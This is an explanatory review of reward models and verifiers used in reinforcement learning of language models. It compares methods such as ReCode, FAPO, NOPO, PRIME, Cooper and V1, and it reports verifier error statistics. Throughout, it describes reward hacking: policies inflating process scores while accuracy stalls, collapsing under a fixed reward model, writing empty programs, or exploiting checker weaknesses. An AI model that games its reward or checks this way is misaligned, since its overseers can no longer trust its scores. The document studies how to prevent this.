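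ReCode's policy also used 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than the outcome-only policy, with similar reductions at every level of difficulty, so it didn't get its process scores by writing more. Fan and colleagues attribute the reduction to more effective reasoning, but the reward model may also have learned to prefer concise plans.

Fan and colleagues tested the three formulas for 500 training steps. The hard gate did best on LiveCodeBench and addition did worst. Under addition, the average process score reached almost 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. With the hard gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate as coding improved. Both runs used the same reward model, so training it on degraded plans had not been enough to prevent reward hacking.

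The choice of reward model matters even with a hard gate. When Fan and colleagues replaced theirs with Skywork-Reward, a public model, the policy improved less, although the two models score within a point of each other on LCB-RB. Process scores can also complement a more detailed outcome reward. After 400 steps, a policy trained with a reward that distinguishes failed tests, runtime errors and compilation errors solved 40 of the 166 problems, compared with 42 for ReCode and 45 for the two combined.

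### When every rollout fails

The hard gate doesn't help on problems the policy can't yet solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that gating rewards for good behaviour behind correctness stopped an agent from exploiting those rewards. This worked because the correctness measure gave partial credit, so a meaningful share of rollouts passed the gate. When almost nothing passes, the guide recommends fine-tuning on worked examples first, adding partial credit or starting with easier problems.

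VeriGate takes the opposite approach to ReCode, using process scores only when every rollout in a group fails. For all other groups, it uses ordinary GRPO with the outcome reward. Failed rollouts can still contain steps worth rewarding, since *EP-GRPO* found that 51.5% of the steps in wrong solutions were correct.

The table gives the mean accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy over six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO with the outcome reward alone reached 24.8.

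| Form of the process score | Replaces the outcome reward everywhere | Used only when all rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole solution | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

The process score produced a small accuracy gain when restricted to all-fail groups, but did harm without that restriction. The gain complicates the case against addition, because in an all-fail group the method with one score per solution favours the best-scored wrong reasoning, exactly as addition did in the worked example. The harm that Fan and colleagues saw may therefore depend on the scorer, or on addition's effect in groups where some rollouts pass.

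The abstract of *VeriGate* reports average accuracy gains of about 20% for this policy and 12% for a larger one. Those figures average the percentage change on each benchmark, so a rise from 15.1 to 27.7 on one benchmark counts as an 84% gain. Mean accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the smaller policy and from 42.0 to 43.6 for the larger. Dr. GRPO, which uses no process scores, reached a mean accuracy of 26.6 with the smaller policy.

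VeriGate's step-by-step version could also reward a policy for writing longer solutions. It credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the solution. If all step scores are positive, early steps get more credit than late ones, and each added step raises the credit of every step before it. The paper proves that shifting or rescaling all these sums equally doesn't change the advantages, but adding steps changes the sums by different amounts, so the proof doesn't cover this case.

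### Penalising right answers with flawed reasoning

FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization) replaces the continuous process score with a judgment of whether a correct answer has a flaw in its reasoning. Its detector is a generative verifier trained from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. To build the training set, Ding and colleagues had models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer mathematics questions and kept only the solutions with correct final answers. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked each solution three times for its first error, and solutions stayed in the set only if all three checks gave the same result. The flaws in the set therefore arose naturally.

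The detector learns by reinforcement learning. It receives 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When it correctly reports a flaw, it also loses

`|predicted step − actual step| / number of steps`

If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4 and the detector names step 7, the detector's reward is 0.7. A detector that correctly guesses that a solution contains a flaw but names the wrong step therefore gets a smaller reward than one that names the right step.

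On a test set of correct answers with and without flaws, the untrained model caught 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4% of its reports were right. After training, it caught 91.4% of the flawed solutions, and 87.5% of its reports were right. Its F1 score rose from 81.2 to 89.4, just above the 87.8 of the model that supplied the labels. About one in eight of the trained model's reports is still a false alarm, which reduces the reward for a sound solution.

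During policy training, sound correct rollouts receive 1, wrong ones −1, and correct but flawed ones 1 − λ. With the default λ of 1, a flawed rollout receives 0. Its effect depends on the rest of the group:

| Group of four | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 1 flawed, 2 wrong | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 sound, 1 flawed, 1 wrong | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

While wrong rollouts outnumber sound ones, the update still makes flawed solutions more likely. Once sound rollouts are in the majority, it makes them less likely. The general condition for the change is

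`sound rollouts / wrong rollouts > 2/λ − 1`

Ding and colleagues describe this as a shift from an early stage of training to a later one, but GRPO calculates advantages within each group, so the shift happens problem by problem, starting with the easiest. This suits their finding that flawed solutions help a policy at first. When they gave flawed rollouts the same reward as wrong ones from the start, the policy improved more slowly early on than with the outcome reward alone, but ended up better.

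With a 32-billion-parameter policy, FAPO raised the average score over six benchmarks covering mathematics, code and general science from 51.0 to 54.8, with gains on all six. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on the 2024 AIME and from 10.9% to 1.7% on the 2025 AIME. On multiple-choice science questions it fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%, perhaps because guessing is easier there. Qwen3-32B judged the reasoning for these figures and had also labelled the detector's training data, so the judge and the detector may miss the same flaws. People who checked 60 correct answers from each policy also found less flawed reasoning with FAPO (9 answers) than without it (15), but the sample is small.

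The default penalty may be too weak. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored 32.1 with no penalty, 36.8 with λ = 1, and 39.6 with a setting in which flawed rollouts lose out once there is one sound rollout for every two wrong ones. The paper lists λ as −1/3 for that last setting, but its formula gives 4/3. The −1/3 is 1 − λ, the reward a flawed rollout would receive.

Ding and colleagues also tried a finer process reward, the share of steps before the first error. The policy began to leave out any step it wasn't very likely to get right, and progress stalled. A single verdict gives the policy fewer ways to raise its reward than a score for every step. The detector adds less than 20% to training time.

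### Checks that can only reject

The hard gate and FAPO both assume that an answer is right if it passes the outcome check, but many checks can't guarantee that. A program that passes two tests might still fail the next ten, even though failing any one test shows that it has a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this for answers from Qwen3-4B. The table gives the results as percentages.

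| Check | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that the check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 20.7 | 91.3 |
| Public tests, TACO | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| Format and domain rules, logic puzzles | 73.0 | 34.8 |
| The same model as judge, olympiad problems | 46.3 | 12.5 |

Rejections are much more reliable than acceptances. Every answer that failed the tests or rules was wrong, as were 95.8% of the answers the model rejected when acting as judge. GRPO still reinforces accepted answers, even though 64.5% of those on TACO are wrong.

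Their method, NOPO, only lowers the probability of rejected answers. For each one, it adds this loss:

`(2/β) · log( 1 + (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β )`

As in DPO, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting policy. The push to lower an answer's probability weakens as that probability falls below its starting value. With β = 0.1, the push falls to about a quarter of its initial strength once the answer's log-probability has dropped by 20.

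Lowering the probability of one wrong answer may raise the probability of other wrong answers. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the check accepted. If the check accepts one of four rollouts, the three rejected ones each get a weight of 0.25. If it accepts none, the group has no effect. Accepted answers show that the policy can produce an alternative to the rejected ones, but NOPO never reinforces them directly.

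Xu, He and colleagues mainly report pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 46.9 before training, 48.9 after GRPO and 52.9 after NOPO. In these runs, the policies trained on the test problems, although only with the partial checks. Training on CodeContests and testing on three other coding benchmarks is a better test. There, NOPO averaged 29.5, compared with 23.3 for GRPO and 23.7 before training.

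A user who takes only one answer would be better off with GRPO:

| Qwen3-4B on CodeContests | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

NOPO preserves and widens the range of solutions that the policy can find, but hardly raises the chance that a given attempt is correct. On LiveCodeBench, the trained model's single-attempt accuracy fell slightly below the starting model's. This limits NOPO's use in the setting it was designed for, because someone without a complete check can't easily tell which of 16 attempts is correct. NOPO also needs a check that catches many failures. On the olympiad problems, where the judge rejected only about one wrong answer in ten, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with one model and trailed it by 0.5 with another.

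### Matching the reward to the scorer

A reward model that gives each solution one score, such as CRPL's, works best behind a hard gate, provided that the outcome check is reliable and the policy already passes it fairly often. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for visual evidence, multiplies the outcome by the process score instead of adding them. Multiplying requires a more accurate scorer, because a low score can give a correct rollout a negative advantage. For example, if two of four rollouts are correct, with process scores of 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying gives rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct rollout with the lower score has a negative advantage. ReCode's formula gives 1.9, 1.1, 0 and 0, so both correct rollouts stay above the mean of 0.75.

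For hard problems with few passes, a scorer that judges single steps is more useful as a fallback for groups in which every attempt fails. It needs to be accurate on failed attempts at hard problems, where Agrawal, Liu and Huang found their process reward model's scores least reliable. A detector that is good at spotting flaws but poor at fine grading suits FAPO's fixed penalty, though its false alarms matter more as λ rises. Incomplete tests or rules that catch most failures suit NOPO if the aim is to find at least one correct solution among many.

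Adding other measures to the outcome reward isn't always harmful. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added measures of whether the reasoning was sufficient and whether it influenced the answer. Both measures improved while accuracy stayed about the same. The gain in sufficiency remained under a stricter test that removed restatements of the question, which are an obvious way to exploit that measure.

A process reward can also be useful early and harmful later. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents with a process reward at a fixed weight. After 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, and 44.1% of the final policy's rollouts ran out of room before finishing, compared with 0.3% when training used the outcome reward alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought the average on three types of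 task to 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from the outcome reward alone. On a fourth type, this schedule improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for the outcome reward alone.

All of these designs depend on some outside check. If there is none, as may be the case for open-ended writing or advice, the learned score has to supply the whole reward, and its errors can affect every group. Developers can still limit the effect of these errors by updating the scorer as the policy changes.

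## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

A reward model can become less accurate during reinforcement learning even if its parameters stay fixed, because its accuracy depends on the responses it scores and every policy update changes those responses. *EvoRS* (2026), which deals with open-ended tasks, describes this as a loop in which the reward system shapes each policy update and the updated policy changes the responses it scores next.

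Suppose 98% of a policy's wrong solutions contain arithmetic slips and 2% misread a word. The reward model accepts 1% of the slips and 90% of the misreadings, so its false positive rate is 2.8%. Misreadings earn more reward, so training makes them more common. Once they make up half of the wrong solutions, the false positive rate is about 46%, but on the original test set it would still be 2.8%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the general point that accuracy on one distribution of responses does not guarantee accuracy on the distribution that an optimised policy produces.

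A reward model can become stale as the policy trains. The usual remedy is to keep training it on new rollouts, which requires a steady supply of labels and negative examples.

### Using the policy's own failures

The easiest negatives to obtain are rollouts that an answer check has just rejected, because nobody has to write or edit a wrong solution. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these rollouts in PRIME, a method that updates a process reward model at every training step.

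Process reward models normally need a label for each step. PRIME avoids this with a technique from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is an ordinary language model that scores a response with DPO's log-ratio, using its own probabilities in place of the policy's. The reference model is by default a frozen copy of the starting policy. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the score is a sum with one term per token. Training applies binary cross-entropy to the whole sum, using only the label for the final answer. The individual terms then serve as process rewards. With the formula's constant β set to 0.05, a token gets a reward of about 0.035 if the reward model assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does.

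At each step of PRIME, the policy writes four rollouts for each of 256 problems. A rule checks the mathematics answers, and tests check the programs. PRIME drops problems that the policy solves too often or too rarely, updates the reward model on the remaining rollouts, and trains the policy on the sum of the process and outcome returns. The reward model starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first it scores every token zero. It learns about right and wrong answers only from the policy's rollouts.

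Cui and colleagues tested whether the updates mattered by training another reward model in advance on 500,000 responses from Llama and Qwen models. When they kept this model fixed, its accuracy at telling the policy's right rollouts from its wrong ones started high and steadily fell. When they updated it, its accuracy rose and the policy did better. The reward model with no advance training led to the best policy. They suspect this is because that model had learned only from the policy's own rollouts.

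PRIME's gain over an outcome reward alone is smaller than the paper reports. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 36.9 for the outcome reward alone, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1, so the gain is 2.9 points instead of 4.1. With three other reinforcement learning algorithms, the gain ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 points. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, ran PRIME on four other models. It beat GRPO with an outcome reward by 0.7 and 0.9 points on two Qwen models, but trailed GRPO by 0.3 and 0.6 points on two Llama models.

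PRIME adds the process score to the outcome reward without a gate. When Fan and colleagues did this with a fixed reward model, it led to reward hacking. PRIME may have avoided this because it continually updates its reward model, although the two scorers also differ in other ways.

### Too many right answers

As a policy improves, its rollouts contain fewer negatives. If it solves a problem seven times out of eight, the reward model gets seven right responses for every wrong one. Gao and colleagues report that updating their reward model online without a correction pushed its accuracy towards chance and worked worse than leaving it frozen.

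The method uses two corrections. One shifts the reward model's decision boundary by the log-odds of the policy's success rate on the problem. The other multiplies each response's loss by the share of rollouts with the opposite label. The table shows the total push on the scores from a group of eight rollouts, assuming that every score starts at zero and ignoring a margin that the method also uses.

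| Correction | Push from seven right responses | Push from one wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Shifted boundary | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Shifted boundary and weights | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The shifted boundary alone balances the right and wrong responses, and adding the weights makes the wrong response count seven times as much as all the right ones together. This focuses training on rare failures, but it also amplifies the effect of false labels, which become common among rejected responses as a policy improves.

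### Cooper and VerifyRM

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this labelling problem by using a rule-based checker mainly to identify correct responses. They compared the checker, Math-Verify, with the language model Qwen3-4B on 1,098 mathematics responses from VerifyBench, half of them correct.

| Response | Math-Verify accepts | Math-Verify rejects | Qwen3-4B accepts | Qwen3-4B rejects |
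|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 345 | 204 | 543 | 6 |
| Wrong | 15 | 534 | 58 | 491 |

Of the 360 responses that Math-Verify accepted, 345 (96%) were correct, so accepted rollouts are reliable positive examples. But it also rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, which made up 28% of all its rejections. Using rejected rollouts as negatives would therefore add many false labels to the training data.

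The 96% figure depends on how often the policy is right. If the policy were right only 20% of the time and the error rates stayed the same, 85% of acceptances would be correct. Even the positives would therefore need some caution on hard problems.

Before reinforcement learning started, Hong and colleagues trained VerifyRM, a discriminative reward model that receives the question, the reference answer and a response. For its training set, they had 11 language models each answer 5,917 mathematics problems, giving 65,087 responses. Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B labelled every response, and Hong and colleagues kept the 58,738 on which the two agreed.

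Qwen3-4B disagreed with 5,883 of the rule's 32,502 rejections, but only 466 of its 32,585 acceptances. Many of those 5,883 responses are probably correct answers in unusual formats. Dropping them keeps the labels clean but removes examples of the cases where a learned verifier could improve on the rule. VerifyRM still reached 89.4% accuracy on VerifyBench's mathematics questions, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify. General reward models that didn't see the reference answer scored between 47% and 53%.

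Cooper then trains the policy and VerifyRM together. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 rollouts, and VerifyRM scores them. These scores are the policy's whole reward, and GRPO turns them into advantages.
2. Math-Verify checks the same rollouts. Cooper picks one of the accepted rollouts at random as the positive example.
3. An assistant language model rewrites that rollout into a wrong solution.
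4. Math-Verify checks the rewritten solution. If it accepts the answer, the assistant tries again.
5. After the policy update, VerifyRM trains on the pair with the pairwise loss. If Cooper couldn't form a valid pair, the question contributes nothing to this update.

For Tim's streaming problem, the positive example might be a rollout that reaches $34. The assistant could apply the 20% discount to all three services, which gives a total of $24 and a saving of $36. Math-Verify would reject the $36 answer because it doesn't match $34, and the two solutions would form a pair.

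Step 4 relies on the checker's rejections, which are less reliable than its acceptances. They are more likely to be right here because the assistant is trying to write wrong solutions. If the assistant accidentally left the answer correct in 10% of rewrites, about 4% of those kept as negatives would be mislabelled, given the checker's error rates, compared with 28% of rejected responses in the VerifyBench sample. The true figure may be lower because each rewrite starts from a rollout whose format the checker could read.

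### What Cooper's results show

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the simple mean of the five scores.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.57 | 38.50 |
| Math-Verify | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.17 | 24.80 |
| VerifyRM, updated with Cooper | 58.02 | 42.69 |

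Cooper beats the rule by about half a point with each policy, a lead that another training run could reverse. Its larger benefit is avoiding the collapse seen with a fixed VerifyRM. The paper understates that collapse for the Qwen policy, printing an average of 38.91 when the five scores in the row average 29.17. The printed average for the starting model, 54.93, is also slightly too high. The policy therefore lost about 25 points, rather than the 16 implied by the printed averages.

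With the fixed reward model, the average training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while accuracy on MATH500 dropped. This happened even though the reward model, VerifyRM, had the answer key and was right on nine out of ten benchmark questions. With Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

However, the policy trained with Math-Verify alone didn't collapse either. Cooper already requires a rule like this, and using the rule alone as the reward works almost as well, so these experiments are stronger evidence against fixed learned rewards than for Cooper. Cooper would be more valuable where the rule rejects so many right answers that training on it alone limits the policy's improvement.

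It's also unclear how the updates prevent the collapse. Hong and colleagues say that the reward model adapts and closes off ways to exploit it. But Cooper's negatives are always rewritten versions of correct rollouts. When the policy finds a wrong response that VerifyRM overrates, Cooper doesn't use that response as a negative, so it can correct the error only indirectly. PRIME, by contrast, trains its reward model directly on the wrong rollouts that the model has just scored.

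The rewritten solutions may also be easy to reject. Hong and colleagues say that the assistant keeps the structure of the reasoning and introduces errors, but the printed instruction is to write a "completely incorrect and misleading response" with wrong reasoning throughout. VerifyRM can also compare the final answer with the reference answer. Once it scores the two solutions in such a pair far apart, the pairwise loss hardly changes it. During training, its accuracy on VerifyBench stayed within half a point of 89.7%. This is evidence of stability, as Hong and colleagues argue, but small updates from easy pairs would produce the same result.

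A useful experiment would change only the negatives in Cooper, for example to rollouts that both Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B reject. These would include the policy's current exploits, and requiring agreement would remove most of the false labels. The paper's ablation instead rounds VerifyRM's scores to 0 or 1, which lowers the average from 58.02 to 57.86. This suggests fine differences between scores contribute little.

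### One model as solver and verifier

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, train a single language model both to solve coding problems and to judge the solutions. For each problem, the model writes four programs, and tests determine which are right. The same model then compares programs in pairs and gives each one a score, v, which training rescales to lie between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a program that passes every test and y = 0 for any other, the verification reward for each program is

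`1 − |v − y|` if `|v − y| ≤ 0.2`, and 0 otherwise

and the reward for a comparison is the average over the two programs. The programs themselves earn rewards only from the tests. A wrong program therefore can't earn more by getting a high score from the verifier, as it could in Cooper.

The cutoff at 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse, in which the model settles on a score of 0.5 for every program and doesn't learn to tell right programs from wrong ones. Without the cutoff, a score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5 for any program. A model with some idea of whether a program is right can get more on average by giving a score of 0 or 1. For a program with a 70% chance of being right, a score of 1 gets 0.7 on average. But a model that can't yet distinguish the programs gains nothing on average from such scores, and a score of 0.5 avoids the risk of a very low reward.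 With the cutoff, a score of 0.5 gets no reward, while a score of 1 for the same program still gets 0.7 on average.

The model can also collapse into writing empty programs. If verification training includes pairs of wrong programs, the model earns the full reward for scoring both 0, which is easiest when the programs are empty. The tests give an empty program no reward, so verification training presumably encourages empty programs through the parameters that writing and verification share. This effect would be strongest when all four programs fail, because the test reward then gives no signal. Singh and colleagues prevent the collapse by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

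Under this rule, the verifier learns nothing from problems on which every program fails. Cooper has the same gap, because it needs an accepted rollout to make a pair. The gap is more dangerous in Cooper because the learned score is the reward. If every rollout is wrong, the one VerifyRM scores highest gets the largest advantage, and nothing from that question corrects VerifyRM.

Singh and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, giving each method eight rollouts per problem. The ordinary method used all eight to write programs, while theirs used four for programs and four for comparisons. Their method still raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Learning to judge programs seems to have helped the model write them.

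Another experiment tests the effect of stale training data more directly. The starting model wrote eight solutions to each problem before training, and the verifier learned from these throughout training instead of from the model's current solutions. When each trained model chose among its own solutions, the model whose verifier had learned from current solutions did better on all three benchmarks. Both verifiers learned from the model's own mistakes, so the timing of those mistakes mattered as well as their source.

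### Forgetting old errors

PRIME, Cooper and V1 all train the scorer on material from the current policy. When the policy stops making a mistake, examples of that mistake disappear from the training data. The scorer can then lose the ability to detect the mistake, and the policy can start making it again. APRM reduces this risk by also using negatives from earlier versions of its error generator.

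Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, measured the effect of keeping old negatives. Their policy learns to imitate a stronger chat model, and the scorer learns to rate the stronger model's responses above the policy's. They prove that, for a given prompt, the ideal score under the pairwise loss is

`log( τ(y) / q(y) ) + constant`

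where τ(y) is the probability that the stronger model writes response y, and q(y) is its probability among the negatives. The choice of negatives therefore changes the reward itself. Suppose the stronger model gives a good type of answer 80% of the time and a bad type 20% of the time, while the policy currently does the reverse. Training only on current responses gives the good type a lead of 2.77. If half of the negatives come from earlier policies that produced each type equally often, the lead falls to 2.01. The good type still scores higher, but the reward reacts less to the policy's latest change.

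The method draws half of each training batch for the scorer from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. These replace new comparisons, so the scorer trains on the same amount of data. The policy still trains only on new responses. Over 748 updates in one run, the scorer's accuracy on current responses fell below chance once, compared with six times without the pool. Its lowest accuracy rose from 41.4% to 46.1%. Average chat scores improved by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two policies and three judges.

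The gains are modest, and the dips were rare even without the pool. The pool also holds only about 16 steps of history, so it can't protect against a mistake that returns after hundreds of steps. The same idea would be easy to try for a mathematics reward model because the old rollouts already have labels. Labels for whether an answer is correct stay valid, but a process label can become outdated if it estimates how often the policy will succeed from a given step.

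### When updating is worth the cost

PRIME needs no extra rollouts or labels, but it has to store and train a second language model alongside the policy. Cooper does too, and it also needs at least one rewrite for each question with an accepted rollout. Ten passes through 10,000 questions could require about 100,000 rewrites, plus retries. V1 doesn't need a second model, but it loses half of the rollouts that could have been used to write solutions.

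The order of the updates seems to matter less. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates its reward model before scoring the rest of each batch, so that the scores fit the current policy. When Cui and colleagues tried a similar order in PRIME, it made the reward model more accurate, but the policy's outcome reward stayed about the same.

Updating the reward model doesn't guarantee stable training either. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier online methods for learning from human preferences improved for a number of batches and then got sharply worse. Its method also alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, but needed a change to the policy's update rule to avoid the same decline.

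The labels also have to come from outside the two models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a scorer and a policy that adapt to each other without outside labels can settle on shared shortcuts. PRIME and Cooper get their labels from answer keys, and V1 gets them from tests. Open-ended writing has neither, so a developer would need to keep collecting some human judgements, because retraining the reward model on its own verdicts would reinforce its existing errors.

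Updating the reward model is most worthwhile when a learned score makes up much of the reward, training runs long enough for the policy to change substantially, and reliable labels are available for at least some new rollouts. If a rule already judges nearly every answer correctly, using the rule alone is simpler and, on Cooper's evidence, almost as good. If the learned score only ranks programs that have passed every test, an outdated scorer can do less damage, and occasional retraining may be enough. A developer can decide when to retrain by regularly checking how well the scorer separates correct from incorrect recent rollouts, as Cui and colleagues did.

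## Measuring whether the reward model and the policy improved

A reward model can do well on a labelled test set and still train a worse policy than a simple rule does. The table lists five kinds of test, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled responses or pairs | The scorer separates good from bad in that sample | Errors on other responses, including those of a later policy |
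| False positives on responses built to mislead | The scorer rejects those particular tricks | Tricks that nobody tried |
| Better selection or search at test time | High-scoring responses are better than average ones | What happens when a policy trains on the scores |
| A better policy than outcome-only training at equal compute | The scores taught the policy something useful | Whether the benchmark, model or random seed flattered the result |
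| A gain confirmed by a check never used as the reward | The policy improved by a standard it didn't train on | Errors that the check shares with the reward |

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, explains why accuracy alone is weak evidence that a verifier will work well as a reward. The verifier's errors average out when the responses weren't selected for their scores. But reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce responses that score highly, so one rare type of overrated response can make the reward useless.

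### Accuracy on labelled responses

An accuracy figure applies only to the kind of response tested. In their October 2026 review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no answer key. As the models it judged got stronger, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%. It also rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

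Small test sets add sampling error. If a scorer has accuracy a on n independent pairs, the 95% margin is approximately

`1.96 · √( a(1 − a) / n )`

Fan and colleagues' CRPL reward model scored 62.6% on the 219 pairs of LCB-RB, their test of naturally flawed plans. The 95% margin of error is 6.4 points, so the range is about 56% to 69%. This range excludes the 50% expected from guessing, but it includes the scores of Skywork-Reward (61.6%), GPT-4-Turbo (63.7%) and DeepSeek-V3 (66.9%), so the test is poor evidence about which of the four is best. The true margin may be wider because one problem can supply several pairs. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,250 independent pairs.

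When two scorers judge the same pairs, the statistical significance of a lead depends on its size and on how many pairs they rank differently. The CRPL model's 11-pair lead over the model trained on numerical scores would pass the usual 5% significance test only if the two models disagreed on no more than about 25 pairs. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 105. The published totals don't include the number of disagreements, but it is easy to calculate when researchers release each verdict.

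### The index J

Accuracy also hides the balance between false positives and false negatives. Gupta and Joshi combine the two rates in a measure called Youden's index:

`J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate`

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts responses at random or accepts everything has a J of 0. A negative J means that the verifier accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than right ones.

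If the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the response is right, a right response gets an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong one gets an average reward equal to the false positive rate. J is the difference between these averages. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so this difference pushes the policy towards right responses. With a J of 0.5, the push is half as strong as with a perfect verifier, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

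The table applies the index to two scorers from Gupta and Joshi's review. The last column gives the share of accepted responses that are correct, assuming half of all responses are correct.

| Scorer | False positives | False negatives | J | Accepted responses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 97% |
| A language model as verifier, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 71% |

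AceMath-7B-RM does better on the index, but the two sets of rates were measured on different responses. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured the AceMath rates in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, using answers to grade-school problems. They had made half of these answers wrong by changing numbers, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than these altered numbers.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how training with random errors depends on J. If J is positive, the share of wrong responses shrinks. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and randomly flipping the test results. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

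| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more damage. They connect this to their analysis of the last stage of training, but that analysis predicts the opposite order. Their formula for the signal at any one moment fits better. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of right responses over wrong ones is

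`J / √( q(1 − q) )`

where q is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts. When the policy is right 12.8% of the time, this gives 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. When the policy is right 80% of the time, the order reverses, with 0.70 for false negatives and 1.26 for false positives. (These values assume large groups. In groups of eight, the order is the same but the differences are much smaller.)

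The reversal may explain a conflicting result. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* injected random errors while training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, and found that false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. GSM8K is fairly easy for these models. Lu and colleagues measured 71.9% accuracy for the instruction-tuned version of the larger one, far above that in the Python experiment.

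J predicts the direction of learning better than it predicts the final accuracy. In Rad and colleagues' theory, a lower positive J only slows learning, but their runs lasted just 1,410 steps. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors lower the final accuracy when training also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the GSM8K experiments, more rollouts per problem didn't close the accuracy gap. Final accuracy also depends on the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions' rewards flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4.

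### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

J doesn't show whether the verifier's errors depend on what the response contains. In the earlier example, the verifier accepts 90% of solutions that misread a word, but these are so rare at first that its false positive rate is only 2.8%. If it also rejects 15% of correct solutions, J is 0.82, which predicts steady learning.

But a misreading earns 0.90 on average, more than any other type of response, while a right solution earns only 0.85. Training will therefore favour misreading the problem over solving it. If misreadings replaced all the other wrong solutions, J would fall to −0.05. This problem was not visible in the initial J because J weights each type of wrong response by how often the policy produces it at the time of measurement. Developers who recalculate J on recent rollouts will see the fall, but only after the policy has started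 to exploit the error.

### Testing a verifier with faulty inputs

Developers can look for such errors before training anything. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Given a task and its correct answer, a program generates responses with planned faults, so the right verdict on each is known. The verifier and a stricter version of it both check every response, and the developer inspects those that the original accepts and the stricter version rejects.

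For Tim's streaming problem, one such input could be "The saving is not $34. Final answer: $42." A checker that looks for 34 anywhere in the text would accept it. Other inputs could contain two conflicting final answers or no reasoning. The set also needs correct answers in unusual formats, such as "thirty-four dollars", because otherwise a checker that rejects everything would pass.

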